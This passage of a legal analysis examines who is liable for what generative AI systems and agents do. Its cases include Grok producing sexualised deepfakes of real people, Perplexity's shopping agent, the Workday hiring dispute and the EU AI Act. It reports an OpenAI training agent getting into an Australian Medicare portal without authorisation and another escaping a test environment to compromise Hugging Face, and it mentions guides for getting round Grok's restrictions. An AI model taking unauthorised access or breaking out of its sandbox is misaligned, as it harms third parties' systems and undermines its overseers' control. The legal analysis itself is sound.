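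In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) takes the provisional view that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. This is hard to reconcile with the Munich judges' refusal to apply the exception to memorised lyrics. But he advised the court not to answer the questions about training, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The court is still deliberating and need not follow him.

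### Real people undressed by Grok

Copyright cases concern material that exists before the user asks for it. In late 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built into X by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make new pictures. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes how users had Grok edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material, citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

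X first blamed the users. In early January its safety account announced that anyone prompting Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). But an uploader already has the illegal picture, whereas Grok's users supplied a photograph of someone clothed and a sentence, and Grok generated the new image. Grok's own account on X often posted the result as well. X was right that such a user may be guilty, but that doesn't show that X and xAI did nothing themselves.

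By 15 January, X said it had taken steps to stop people creating intimate images through the Grok account. IT Brief UK described the promise more narrowly, as an end to undressing real people where that is illegal. In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website, including some of celebrities and an American politician, and guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

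Regulators have opened many cases but finished few. In Britain, Ofcom (2026), the online safety regulator, began a formal investigation of X on 12 January. It is examining whether X assessed the risk to British users before making significant changes to its service, took proper steps to keep illegal images from them, and removed such images quickly. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Early in the year, it had issued no contravention notice to X or xAI, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (2026). The investigation still appears to have been open in October, when Ofcom (2026) published another update.

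The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly reports X had filed under the Act mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that she cites.

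In the United States, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January, and victims have sued. Vergnolle notes allegations that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images and did not use "industry-standard guardrails". No American court appears to have ruled on whether xAI or the user created the pictures Grok generated.

### Punishing the request and punishing the tool

Legislators can avoid that question by naming the conduct they want to punish, as British law now does for users. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a non-consensual intimate image of an adult or to request its creation, as Compliance Week's *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* (2026) explains. Without the word "request", users might escape punishment as the speakeasy's customers did in *Farrar*, where the statute mentioned only selling. A man who asks Grok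 for such an image is guilty under the British Act whether or not typing the request counts as creating the image. Parliament had passed the offence when the Grok images began to spread, but ministers had not yet brought it into force.

American federal law targets a later step, publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid complaint. A user who has a tool make a fake of an adult and keeps it private has not published it. Grok's public replies are a harder case. The user caused the publication, but an account controlled by the company posted the image, and a prosecutor charging the company would have to prove that it acted knowingly.

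Other laws punish the supplier of the tool. The British government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted for generating child sexual abuse images. The EU amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that undress people, and the ban took effect in December 2026. Such laws work best against a "nudify" app, which does only one thing, like the cigarette-rolling machine. Grok also writes essays and draws landscapes, so a law confined to purpose-built tools might not cover it, just as California's law on gun-milling machines does not cover ordinary mills. To cover Grok, legislators have to specify what safeguards a general-purpose tool must have.

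Britain's Online Safety Act treats what a user generates with an automated tool as the user's own content and makes the platform responsible for limiting its spread. It does not punish the request or the tool. X can therefore break the law even if every picture was legally the user's work. The Act mainly covers search engines and services where people share content with one another, so it applies less easily to Grok's separate website than to X, and Ofcom has questioned xAI separately. This can leave odd gaps. Before the Grok affair, Ofcom had already fined the operator of an AI nudification site, but for failing to check users' ages.

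### Whose words they are under Section 230

American platforms usually answer claims about their users' posts with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The statute defines the provider, or "information content provider", as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims or federal crimes, so it would not protect OpenAI from a songwriter's copyright claim. It matters for libel and for privacy suits like those over Grok.

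The words "in part" are the main obstacle for AI companies. A chatbot's provider loses Section 230's protection if it had a share in creating an answer, even if the user had a share too. The section resembles EPA's rule for chemicals, under which one batch can have two manufacturers. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that an AI that writes poems or polemics does more than select other people's material and so would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have also said that they did not mean it to cover generative AI. Remarks at a hearing aren't law, and courts give little weight to legislators' recollections 27 years later, but the statutory text supports the same conclusion.

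Providers can reply that nobody reads "in part" literally, since a website would then become the author of a libel by correcting its spelling. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit asked whether a service had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Its example was an editor who deletes the word "not" from a user's sentence saying that a man did not steal some artwork. Providers can also argue that a chatbot is a neutral tool whose words derive from other people's texts and the user's prompt, much as a search engine's snippets derive from web pages.

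The Ninth Circuit's test seems to handle the easy cases well. If a user pastes in his own false story about a neighbour and asks for better grammar, the accusation is his, and the provider ought to be protected. If he asks only who the neighbour is and the chatbot invents a conviction for theft, the accusation is the chatbot's alone. Requests in between, such as "write that my neighbour is a thief", are harder, since the user supplied the charge and the model may have supplied convincing details. Grok's pictures seem closer to the invented conviction than to the corrected grammar, because although the user asked for nudity, Grok drew the sexualised body that makes such a picture unlawful.

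A Munich court considered a similar distinction under German law after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies. Techdirt's *Liability stories* reports that the court issued a temporary injunction and treated Google as the direct infringer because the summary was Google's own content, not a list of results. None of the linked sources had made the connection, so Google could not attribute it to anyone else.

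American courts have not settled the question. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 without relying on Section 230, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer. Section 230 may now offer less protection even to the providers it covers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in a social media case that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, objects that the real value of Section 230 was that it ended weak lawsuits at the start.

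### What the model held, what the user typed and what the provider filtered

Memorised text was the most damaging fact in any of these disputes because it showed that the provider had contributed the content before the user arrived. Courthouse News reported that a judge at the hearing in Like Company's case asked whether Google accepted the risk of memorisation, and its lawyer conceded that statistical systems cannot completely exclude it. Where the model has not memorised the text, as with the dolphins, a court has to look at what the system fetched and how closely the answer followed it. For the Grok pictures, it made no difference whether the model had stored a photograph of the victim, because the wrong was depicting her, not copying.

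The simplicity of the prompts helped GEMA. OpenAI has argued the opposite about the prompts in The New York Times's lawsuit over articles that ChatGPT reproduced. In a 2024 motion, OpenAI said that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use, some of them containing passages from the articles it was trying to reproduce. A court might well treat such a user as the cause of the copy. The defence is limited, though, because no prompt can draw a long article out of a model that doesn't contain it. In the image cases, a detailed prompt helps the provider even less, because it makes the user more culpable without reducing the model's part in making the image.

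Filters count in the provider's favour in Europe. Szpunar would excuse some providers that use effective filters, and Ofcom's investigation concerns what X did to prevent harm. In American copyright law, filters could count against the provider. In the volitional conduct cases, courts consider whether a company controlled or selected what it copied, so a provider that inspects every answer looks less like the owner of a photocopier than one that inspects nothing. A New York court had held the online service Prodigy liable as a publisher of its users' messages because it moderated them, and Congress removed that liability in 1996 with Section 230. But the section doesn't apply to copyright, so it doesn't protect a provider that filters song lyrics.

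## AI agents that act for a customer

An AI agent can open websites, fill in forms, run programs and spend money, whereas a chatbot that writes out a song only produces text. The agent's model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. A customer who asks an agent to book the cheapest train to Boston has specified only the goal. The agent may create an account with the railway, accept its terms and decline the insurance, possibly without the customer ever finding out.

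Joseph Roh's customers may not have understood how his mill worked, but they knew it would cut a gun part. A customer using an AI agent, however, can trigger a prohibited act without ever having thought of it.

### Agents in law and agents in software

The law already has rules for agents, meaning people who agree to act for somebody else, the principal, under the principal's control. A contract that an agent signs within his authority binds the principal. That authority covers what the principal told him to do and what the principal's conduct led outsiders to reasonably believe he could do. An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even wrongs it has forbidden. A delivery company is liable when its driver speeds to finish his round and hits a cyclist, but usually not if he has abandoned the round to visit a friend in another town.

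An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because software is not a legal person. It can't consent to anything, own money or be sued. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

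Treating software as an instrument mostly works for contracts. US statutes on electronic commerce recognise contracts that programs make with each other even if no person reviewed them, so a customer whose agent buys the wrong train ticket has probably still bought it.

Treating an AI agent as the customer's tool works less well for wrongs, because the agent's model, unlike a hammer, may choose the step that does the harm. Agency law has rules about discretion, but they assume that the agent could have understood the limits of his job and would himself be liable for crossing them. An employee who commits a burglary on his employer's errand can go to prison whether or not the employer does. An AI agent can't be held liable itself, so if nobody behind it is liable, the wrong goes unanswered in law.

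It can also be unclear who the principal would be. The customer sets the task, but the provider trained the model and can usually stop it. Courts have faced a similar question with temporary workers, whom one firm employs and another directs, and generally look at who controlled the particular work that caused the harm. For an AI agent the answer may be split, since the customer controls the goal and the provider controls most of how the model pursues it.

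### Shopping in the customer's account

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose built-in Assistant can compare products and place orders for a user who has logged in to Amazon. Before the browser came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity released it anyway and declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant disguised its requests as ordinary browsing, broke Amazon's terms of service, carried on after several cease-and-desist notices, and sent private account information to Perplexity's servers.

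Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian statute. It argued that Perplexity enters the store and that, even if customers invited it, the computers belong to Amazon, which has refused it access. Amazon's lawyers called the Assistant "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, 2026). Perplexity argued that the customer enters the store, and that an agent shopping on the customer's instructions acts no differently from a person using a web browser (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026).

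In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win its case against Perplexity, because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. The obvious precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company gathered people's social network accounts in one place. Its users had agreed to this, but the Ninth Circuit held that continuing after Facebook told the company to stop was unauthorised access. Judge Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems and destroy the data they had collected there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The injunction never took effect, because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

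The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* explains that the judges decided the user, not Perplexity, probably "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's tool. The institute had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's reading of the Act.

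The decision depended on how Comet works. EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon's Court Order Was Waiting On* explains that the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's device to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, whereas Power Ventures' own computers had connected to Facebook's.

Perplexity is therefore in roughly the position of someone telling a friend over the phone which aisle of a shop to walk down. The shop may have banned the caller, but he hasn't gone in. The comparison is slightly too favorable to Perplexity, since a shopper on the phone hears each instruction before following it, while Comet can carry out its instructions whether or not the customer is watching. Ropes & Gray describe the Assistant as unable to function without both the user's direction and instructions from the server,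 so it seems fair to say that both parties cause each visit. But the Act prohibits accessing a computer, and the court didn't think that sending instructions to someone else's browser counted as access.

The control-of-equipment test leads to much the same result, because the customer owns the laptop and decides whether the browser runs. But some providers run the agent's browser in their own data centres, so the providers' computers would contact Amazon's directly. The court's reasoning would not obviously protect these providers, even if the customer asked for the same batteries and noticed no difference. A provider that wants its customers to count as the visitors to a site now has a reason to run the browser on the customers' machines, much as Aereo gave each subscriber his own aerial.

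Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court left the August ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)), so the Assistant can keep shopping for now. Because the appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, Amazon may still try to prove its claim with fuller evidence.

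The court also considered the public interest, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. That goes further than the ruling. According to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*, the judges limited their decision to the facts before them and set no general rule on AI agents or on liability under other laws.

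Under the ruling, a user who accesses a site through an agent also accesses whatever else the agent opens along the way. The Act punishes only intentional access, so a customer whose agent opens a stranger's account without his intending it has probably committed no offence. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the provider hasn't accessed the account at all. BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing left a similar gap, because an export could take place without anyone counting as the exporter.

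### The Medicare portal

In the summer of 2026, an agent researching medical spending broke into a government website that nobody had told it to enter. It was not working for a customer. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI was training a model for internal use, without the safeguards it applies to its public products.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent got past the portal's limits without an account or password and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI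 later told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the model had read parts of internal program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. It emailed an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23.

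Some researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the site directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent might have followed the site's directions. OpenAI's own email makes this harder to believe, since reading program files and creating a new one goes well beyond following a link. Neither side had published the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote.

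OpenAI apologised, but described the agent's conduct as something that had happened to the company as well as something it had caused. It first said its models "took actions we did not intend". In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). He said this should not have happened and that OpenAI should have handled its response better.

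The government also spoke of "a rogue AI agent", but it held the company responsible. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and said he had told OpenAI's chief executive so (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). On November 10 he announced a regulator to enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia (Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026)). OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution.

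### Whether anyone intended it

OpenAI is the maker of the breach under either the control-of-equipment test or the primary-benefit test, because it developed the model, ran it on its own equipment, set the task and stood to benefit from the training. A prosecutor would find it harder to prove state of mind.

The blogger seldo describes the problem in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, using another incident. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This would have been a crime if a person had done it, or if anyone at OpenAI had meant the agent to go near Hugging Face, but neither was true.

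For the Medicare portal, the argument is strong under the law as it stood. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but the offender must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the access until the review. Courts usually convict a company based on what its employees or agents did and what they or its managers knew or intended. The AI agent had already failed to get non-public data from another agency, and an employee with that experience would have struggled to claim they didn't know the access was unauthorised. But a model is not an employee, and the law has no settled way to treat what a model has processed as the company's knowledge. The rule about innocent intermediaries doesn't help a prosecution either, because it punishes a person who uses an intermediary to commit a crime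 that the person intends.

The usual reply is that whoever set the system running is responsible for what it does. In *Capability Is Not Culpability*, outsideshot argues that a principal should be liable for whatever an agent does within the scope of its task, and that the blame belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. This is persuasive for compensation. The agent was looking for medical data and got it by a forbidden route, so it resembles a driver who speeds on his rounds more than one who leaves them to see a friend. An employer would have to pay for such a wrong by an employee even if it had forbidden it, and it is hard to see why replacing the employee with software should change that. A California statute already bars defendants in civil cases from raising the defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

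The reply is a weaker reason to punish someone, at least if the fault lies in the prompt. Asking for research on medical spending is harmless. If anyone at OpenAI was at fault, it was more likely for deciding to run a model without the usual safeguards where it could reach live websites. That looks like recklessness if the company knew of the danger. Seldo points out that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this kind of behaviour. A general prediction is not the same as knowing that a particular training run may break into a particular site, but an AI company that took the same risk after the summer of 2026 would have much less of an excuse.

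The Australian review's eighth recommendation seeks to avoid the question of intention by asking officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. This would apply when a company is responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and the company doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government has accepted the recommendation, though that commits it only to considering the offence.

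The proposal resembles the rule in *Park*, under which a supermarket president was guilty because he had the power to fix a rat infestation in his company's warehouse and didn't. A company that had taken reasonable precautions would have a defence even if its agent did serious damage. But the offence as described is aimed at the developer. If a business removed the restrictions from a well-protected model and sent it out onto the internet, that business could most easily have prevented the harm, but the proposed wording doesn't clearly cover it.

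The same break-in could have happened if a paying customer had given a hosted agent the research task. If the agent worked through the customer's own browser, a court following the Ninth Circuit would say that the customer had accessed the portal, even though he had asked only for spending figures. If it worked from the provider's data centre, the provider would look like the intruder, though its staff might never have seen the request. Neither would have intended the break-in, so a criminal charge against either would probably fail. A "failure to prevent" offence would at least give a court a defendant whose conduct it could examine.

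### Software that turns down job applicants

Discrimination law depends less on intent. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice that disadvantages older or Black applicants much more than others can be unlawful even if nobody intended that effect, unless the employer can justify the practice. It is harder to say whether the company that supplies the hiring software is responsible along with the employer.

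Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring sites that run on Workday's software, and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argued that the employers had made Workday their agent by letting its software screen applicants. He used "agent" in its older sense, for a legal person such as Workday, so he did not have to argue that software can be an agent. Workday answered that it only supplied a tool and that its customers set the criteria and made the decisions.

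Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't allege enough about what Workday did, but she allowed him to amend it. In July 2024 she let the amended claim proceed. She reasoned that rejecting some applicants and advancing others is a traditional part of hiring, and that an employer that delegates this work to another company makes that company its agent. As Mobley described it, the software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. She contrasted it with ordinary office software, such as a spreadsheet, whose supplier takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

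She also worried that a vendor might deliberately build a tool that rejected graduates of historically Black colleges without telling the employers who bought it. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so unless the vendor counted as their agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But she rejected Mobley's alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers, and she dismissed his claim that Workday itself had discriminated intentionally.

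In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so the group could be very large. She later extended the action to applicants screened by HiredScore, an AI product Workday had acquired. These rulings allow Mobley to try to prove that the software disadvantages older people and that Workday is the employers' agent. They don't establish either point, and no trial appears to have taken place by late 2026.

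Workday's best argument may be that an agent ordinarily acts under the principal's control. Workday sells its software to thousands of employers, and none of them can direct how its models rank a candidate. An employer can switch the software off, but that doesn't give it control over the ranking, just as being able to stop using a taxi firm doesn't give a customer control over the driving. Judge Lin relied more on the function the employer had delegated than on how closely it supervised the work. A strict requirement of control would be odd here, because the less an employer could understand or adjust a vendor's model, the stronger the vendor's defence would be.

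Her reasoning is in some tension with the Ninth Circuit's treatment of Perplexity. Perplexity's software also does more than carry out fixed instructions, since it chooses where the browser goes next, yet the court regarded it as the customer's tool. Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to whoever accesses a computer and has no equivalent of "any agent". Mobley's theory also allows both companies to be liable. An employer that uses a discriminatory tool remains liable for its own hiring, as a drug's owner remains responsible for a batch that a contract plant has spoiled.

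## How AI legislation divides duties among provider, deployer and user

Derek Mobley has to argue that a software company was the employers' agent because Congress wrote the discrimination laws long before software rejected job applicants. A legislature writing a law for AI can give the vendor and the employer separate duties, as the European Union did in its AI Act of 2024 and Colorado attempted to do the same year.

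The AI Act treats AI systems as products, much as older EU laws treat toys and lifts, and it treats the firm responsible for a system as its maker. It does not determine who made a gun part or a libellous sentence that the system produced. Other laws decide who is responsible for what the system does. But the Act requires the firm to test the system and keep records, which a victim suing under another law could ask to see.

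### Provider and deployer

Article 3 defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, for payment or free. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

Several firms can hold these roles for one product. If a software company builds a hospital triage tool on another company's model, the software company is the provider of the tool, the other company is the provider of the model, and the hospital is the deployer. A patient at home who asks a chatbot about a rash is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the Act gives him no duties.

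Provider status depends more on whose name is on the product than on who did the work. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that has another company develop a model and then markets it is the provider. The EPA, by contrast, would count the company that developed the model as a manufacturer too. The Commission also treats a developer who uploads a model to someone else's online repository as the provider, so the repository doesn't take on the developer's duties by hosting the file.

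The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper written with input from members including Apple and Microsoft, describes two groups of these systems. The first is AI that is a product needing outside safety certification, or a safety component of such a product. The second is AI intended for certain uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

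Before supplying a high-risk system, the provider must assess its risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. When using the system, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, report problems to the provider and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

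If these rules applied to Mobley's case, Workday would have to check its rankings for bias before any employer saw them, and each employer would need someone able to overrule a rejection. Neither could defend itself to a regulator by saying the other had made the decision.

Model providers have separate duties. They must give the companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is among the most capable and so poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

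The Commission's transparency guidelines, adopted in July 2026, include a specific rule for AI agents. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that providers must design an agent to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. The rule concerns agents that deal with people, so it would not have decided Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which had refused to label its shopping assistant's visits to a website. But the disclosure lets a person who makes a bargain through an agent know which user to hold to it.

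### How a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other firm takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the simplest case. Under FDA's guidance, an American supermarket that sells a contractor's medicine as its store brand doesn't become the drug's owner, but a European retailer that put its own brand on another firm's high-risk AI system would become the system's provider. Article 25 lets a contract keep the duties with the original firm, which FDA doesn't allow a quality agreement to do.

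A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. Its personnel department reconfigures the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The retailer has probably become the provider. This is less clear if the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off using the vendor's settings.

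Because the division of duties depends so much on which uses the vendor foresaw, the vendor can influence it by choosing how broadly to assess the tool. If the assessment covers promotions as well as recruitment, customers can use the tool for both without taking over the vendor's duties. A narrower assessment is cheaper for the vendor but leaves customers with more of the work.

A company can change an AI system's purpose without changing the system technically. In another of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. The chat system wasn't high-risk, but the recruiting tool is, and the company has become its provider. If the company instead gives every employee the chat system as an assistant, and somebody in personnel starts asking it to compare candidates,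 CERRE thinks it unclear whether the company becomes a provider. It warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers.

The new firm replaces the original provider as the provider of that particular system, whereas EPA can name both firms. This could leave the duties with a firm that understands the system less well, so the original provider has to help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that it must hand over documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. The amendments also let regulators fine a firm that doesn't.

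The original provider escapes these duties if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It also has a reason to exclude high-risk uses when advertising a system as broadly useful, because Mayer Brown reports that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 would otherwise treat the system as high-risk from the start. One line in the documentation can therefore exempt the company that knows the system best from the heaviest duties. A customer who ignores that line becomes the provider and can't demand the company's help under this rule.

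That is fair to a vendor that sincerely bans a use, but not to one that bans hiring decisions in its terms while its sales staff demonstrate them. The Act's definition of a system's intended purpose addresses this by covering uses described in promotional and sales material as well as in instructions.

Article 25 fits agents least well. If a company gives an agent access to its email and asks it to clear the backlog, the agent might rank forty job applicants and write to the bottom thirty, though neither the provider nor the company decided to use it for recruitment. CERRE concludes that the rule on changed purposes is poorly suited to systems whose purpose "emerges from their own autonomous behaviour", and asks for guidance. A regulator could argue that the company used the agent under its authority and should have limited what it could do with applications. That is a sensible duty for a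 deployer, but it leaves open who should have carried out the assessment.

### Placing on the market, putting into service and using

Article 5 lists practices that the EU bans outright, and its verbs determine whom each ban covers. "Placing on the market" means first supplying a system or model in the EU in the course of business. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, to a deployer or for the supplier's own use, so it covers a company that builds a system for itself and never sells it. These two verbs apply to providers, and "use" applies to deployers. Most of the bans cover all three. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places covers only use, so a company doesn't break it by selling the equipment.

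The Commission treats a model as placed on the market when a provider offers access to it through a programming interface, a cloud service or a chatbot, even if users never receive a copy. BIS concluded in 2014 that a foreigner who uses software on an American server has not received the software. The two positions are compatible because export control concerns who obtains a technology, while product law concerns who is exposed to it. But a hosted provider can't use the BIS reasoning to argue that it hasn't placed a model on the EU market.

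The amendments added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended for such material, or by supplying one without reasonable and adequate safeguards when the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, so an advertising agency whose image tool produces a nude by accident does not break it.

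The rule covers general-purpose chatbots such as Grok as well as purpose-built "nudify" apps. A provider can be liable without knowing about a particular picture, but it isn't strictly liable, because safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably work are enough. If the provider keeps control of its system, for instance through a website, those safeguards could include monitoring for misuse and letting people report it. The corrections expected of a provider also depend on how it released the system, which helps developers of open-weight models, who can't recall their copies.

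The person who asks for the picture at home is not a deployer under the EU's product law, so its ban on use doesn't apply to him. The amendments leave national criminal law in place, so whether he has committed an offence depends on the country. Britain has made the request itself an offence.

### A third of the training compute

Many companies fine-tune an existing general-purpose model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Act doesn't specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, it does so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

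If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and a bank fine-tunes it on its own documents with 10²³, the bank has used one six-hundredth of the original amount and is not a provider of the model. It would become one if it used more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of the original amount. Reaching that threshold would take 1,000 H100 chips about 234 days of continuous running at top speed. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and expects more to do so as companies spend more on them.

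Developers often keep their training figures secret. If the bank doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. With a systemic-risk model, the bank would become a provider at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 39 days on the same chips, which is a sixth of the threshold that would apply if it knew the figure. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the systemic-risk line, the threshold would fall from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², or about a ninetieth. A firm with the staff to run such jobs can probably make a rough estimate, but it has reason to record its method.

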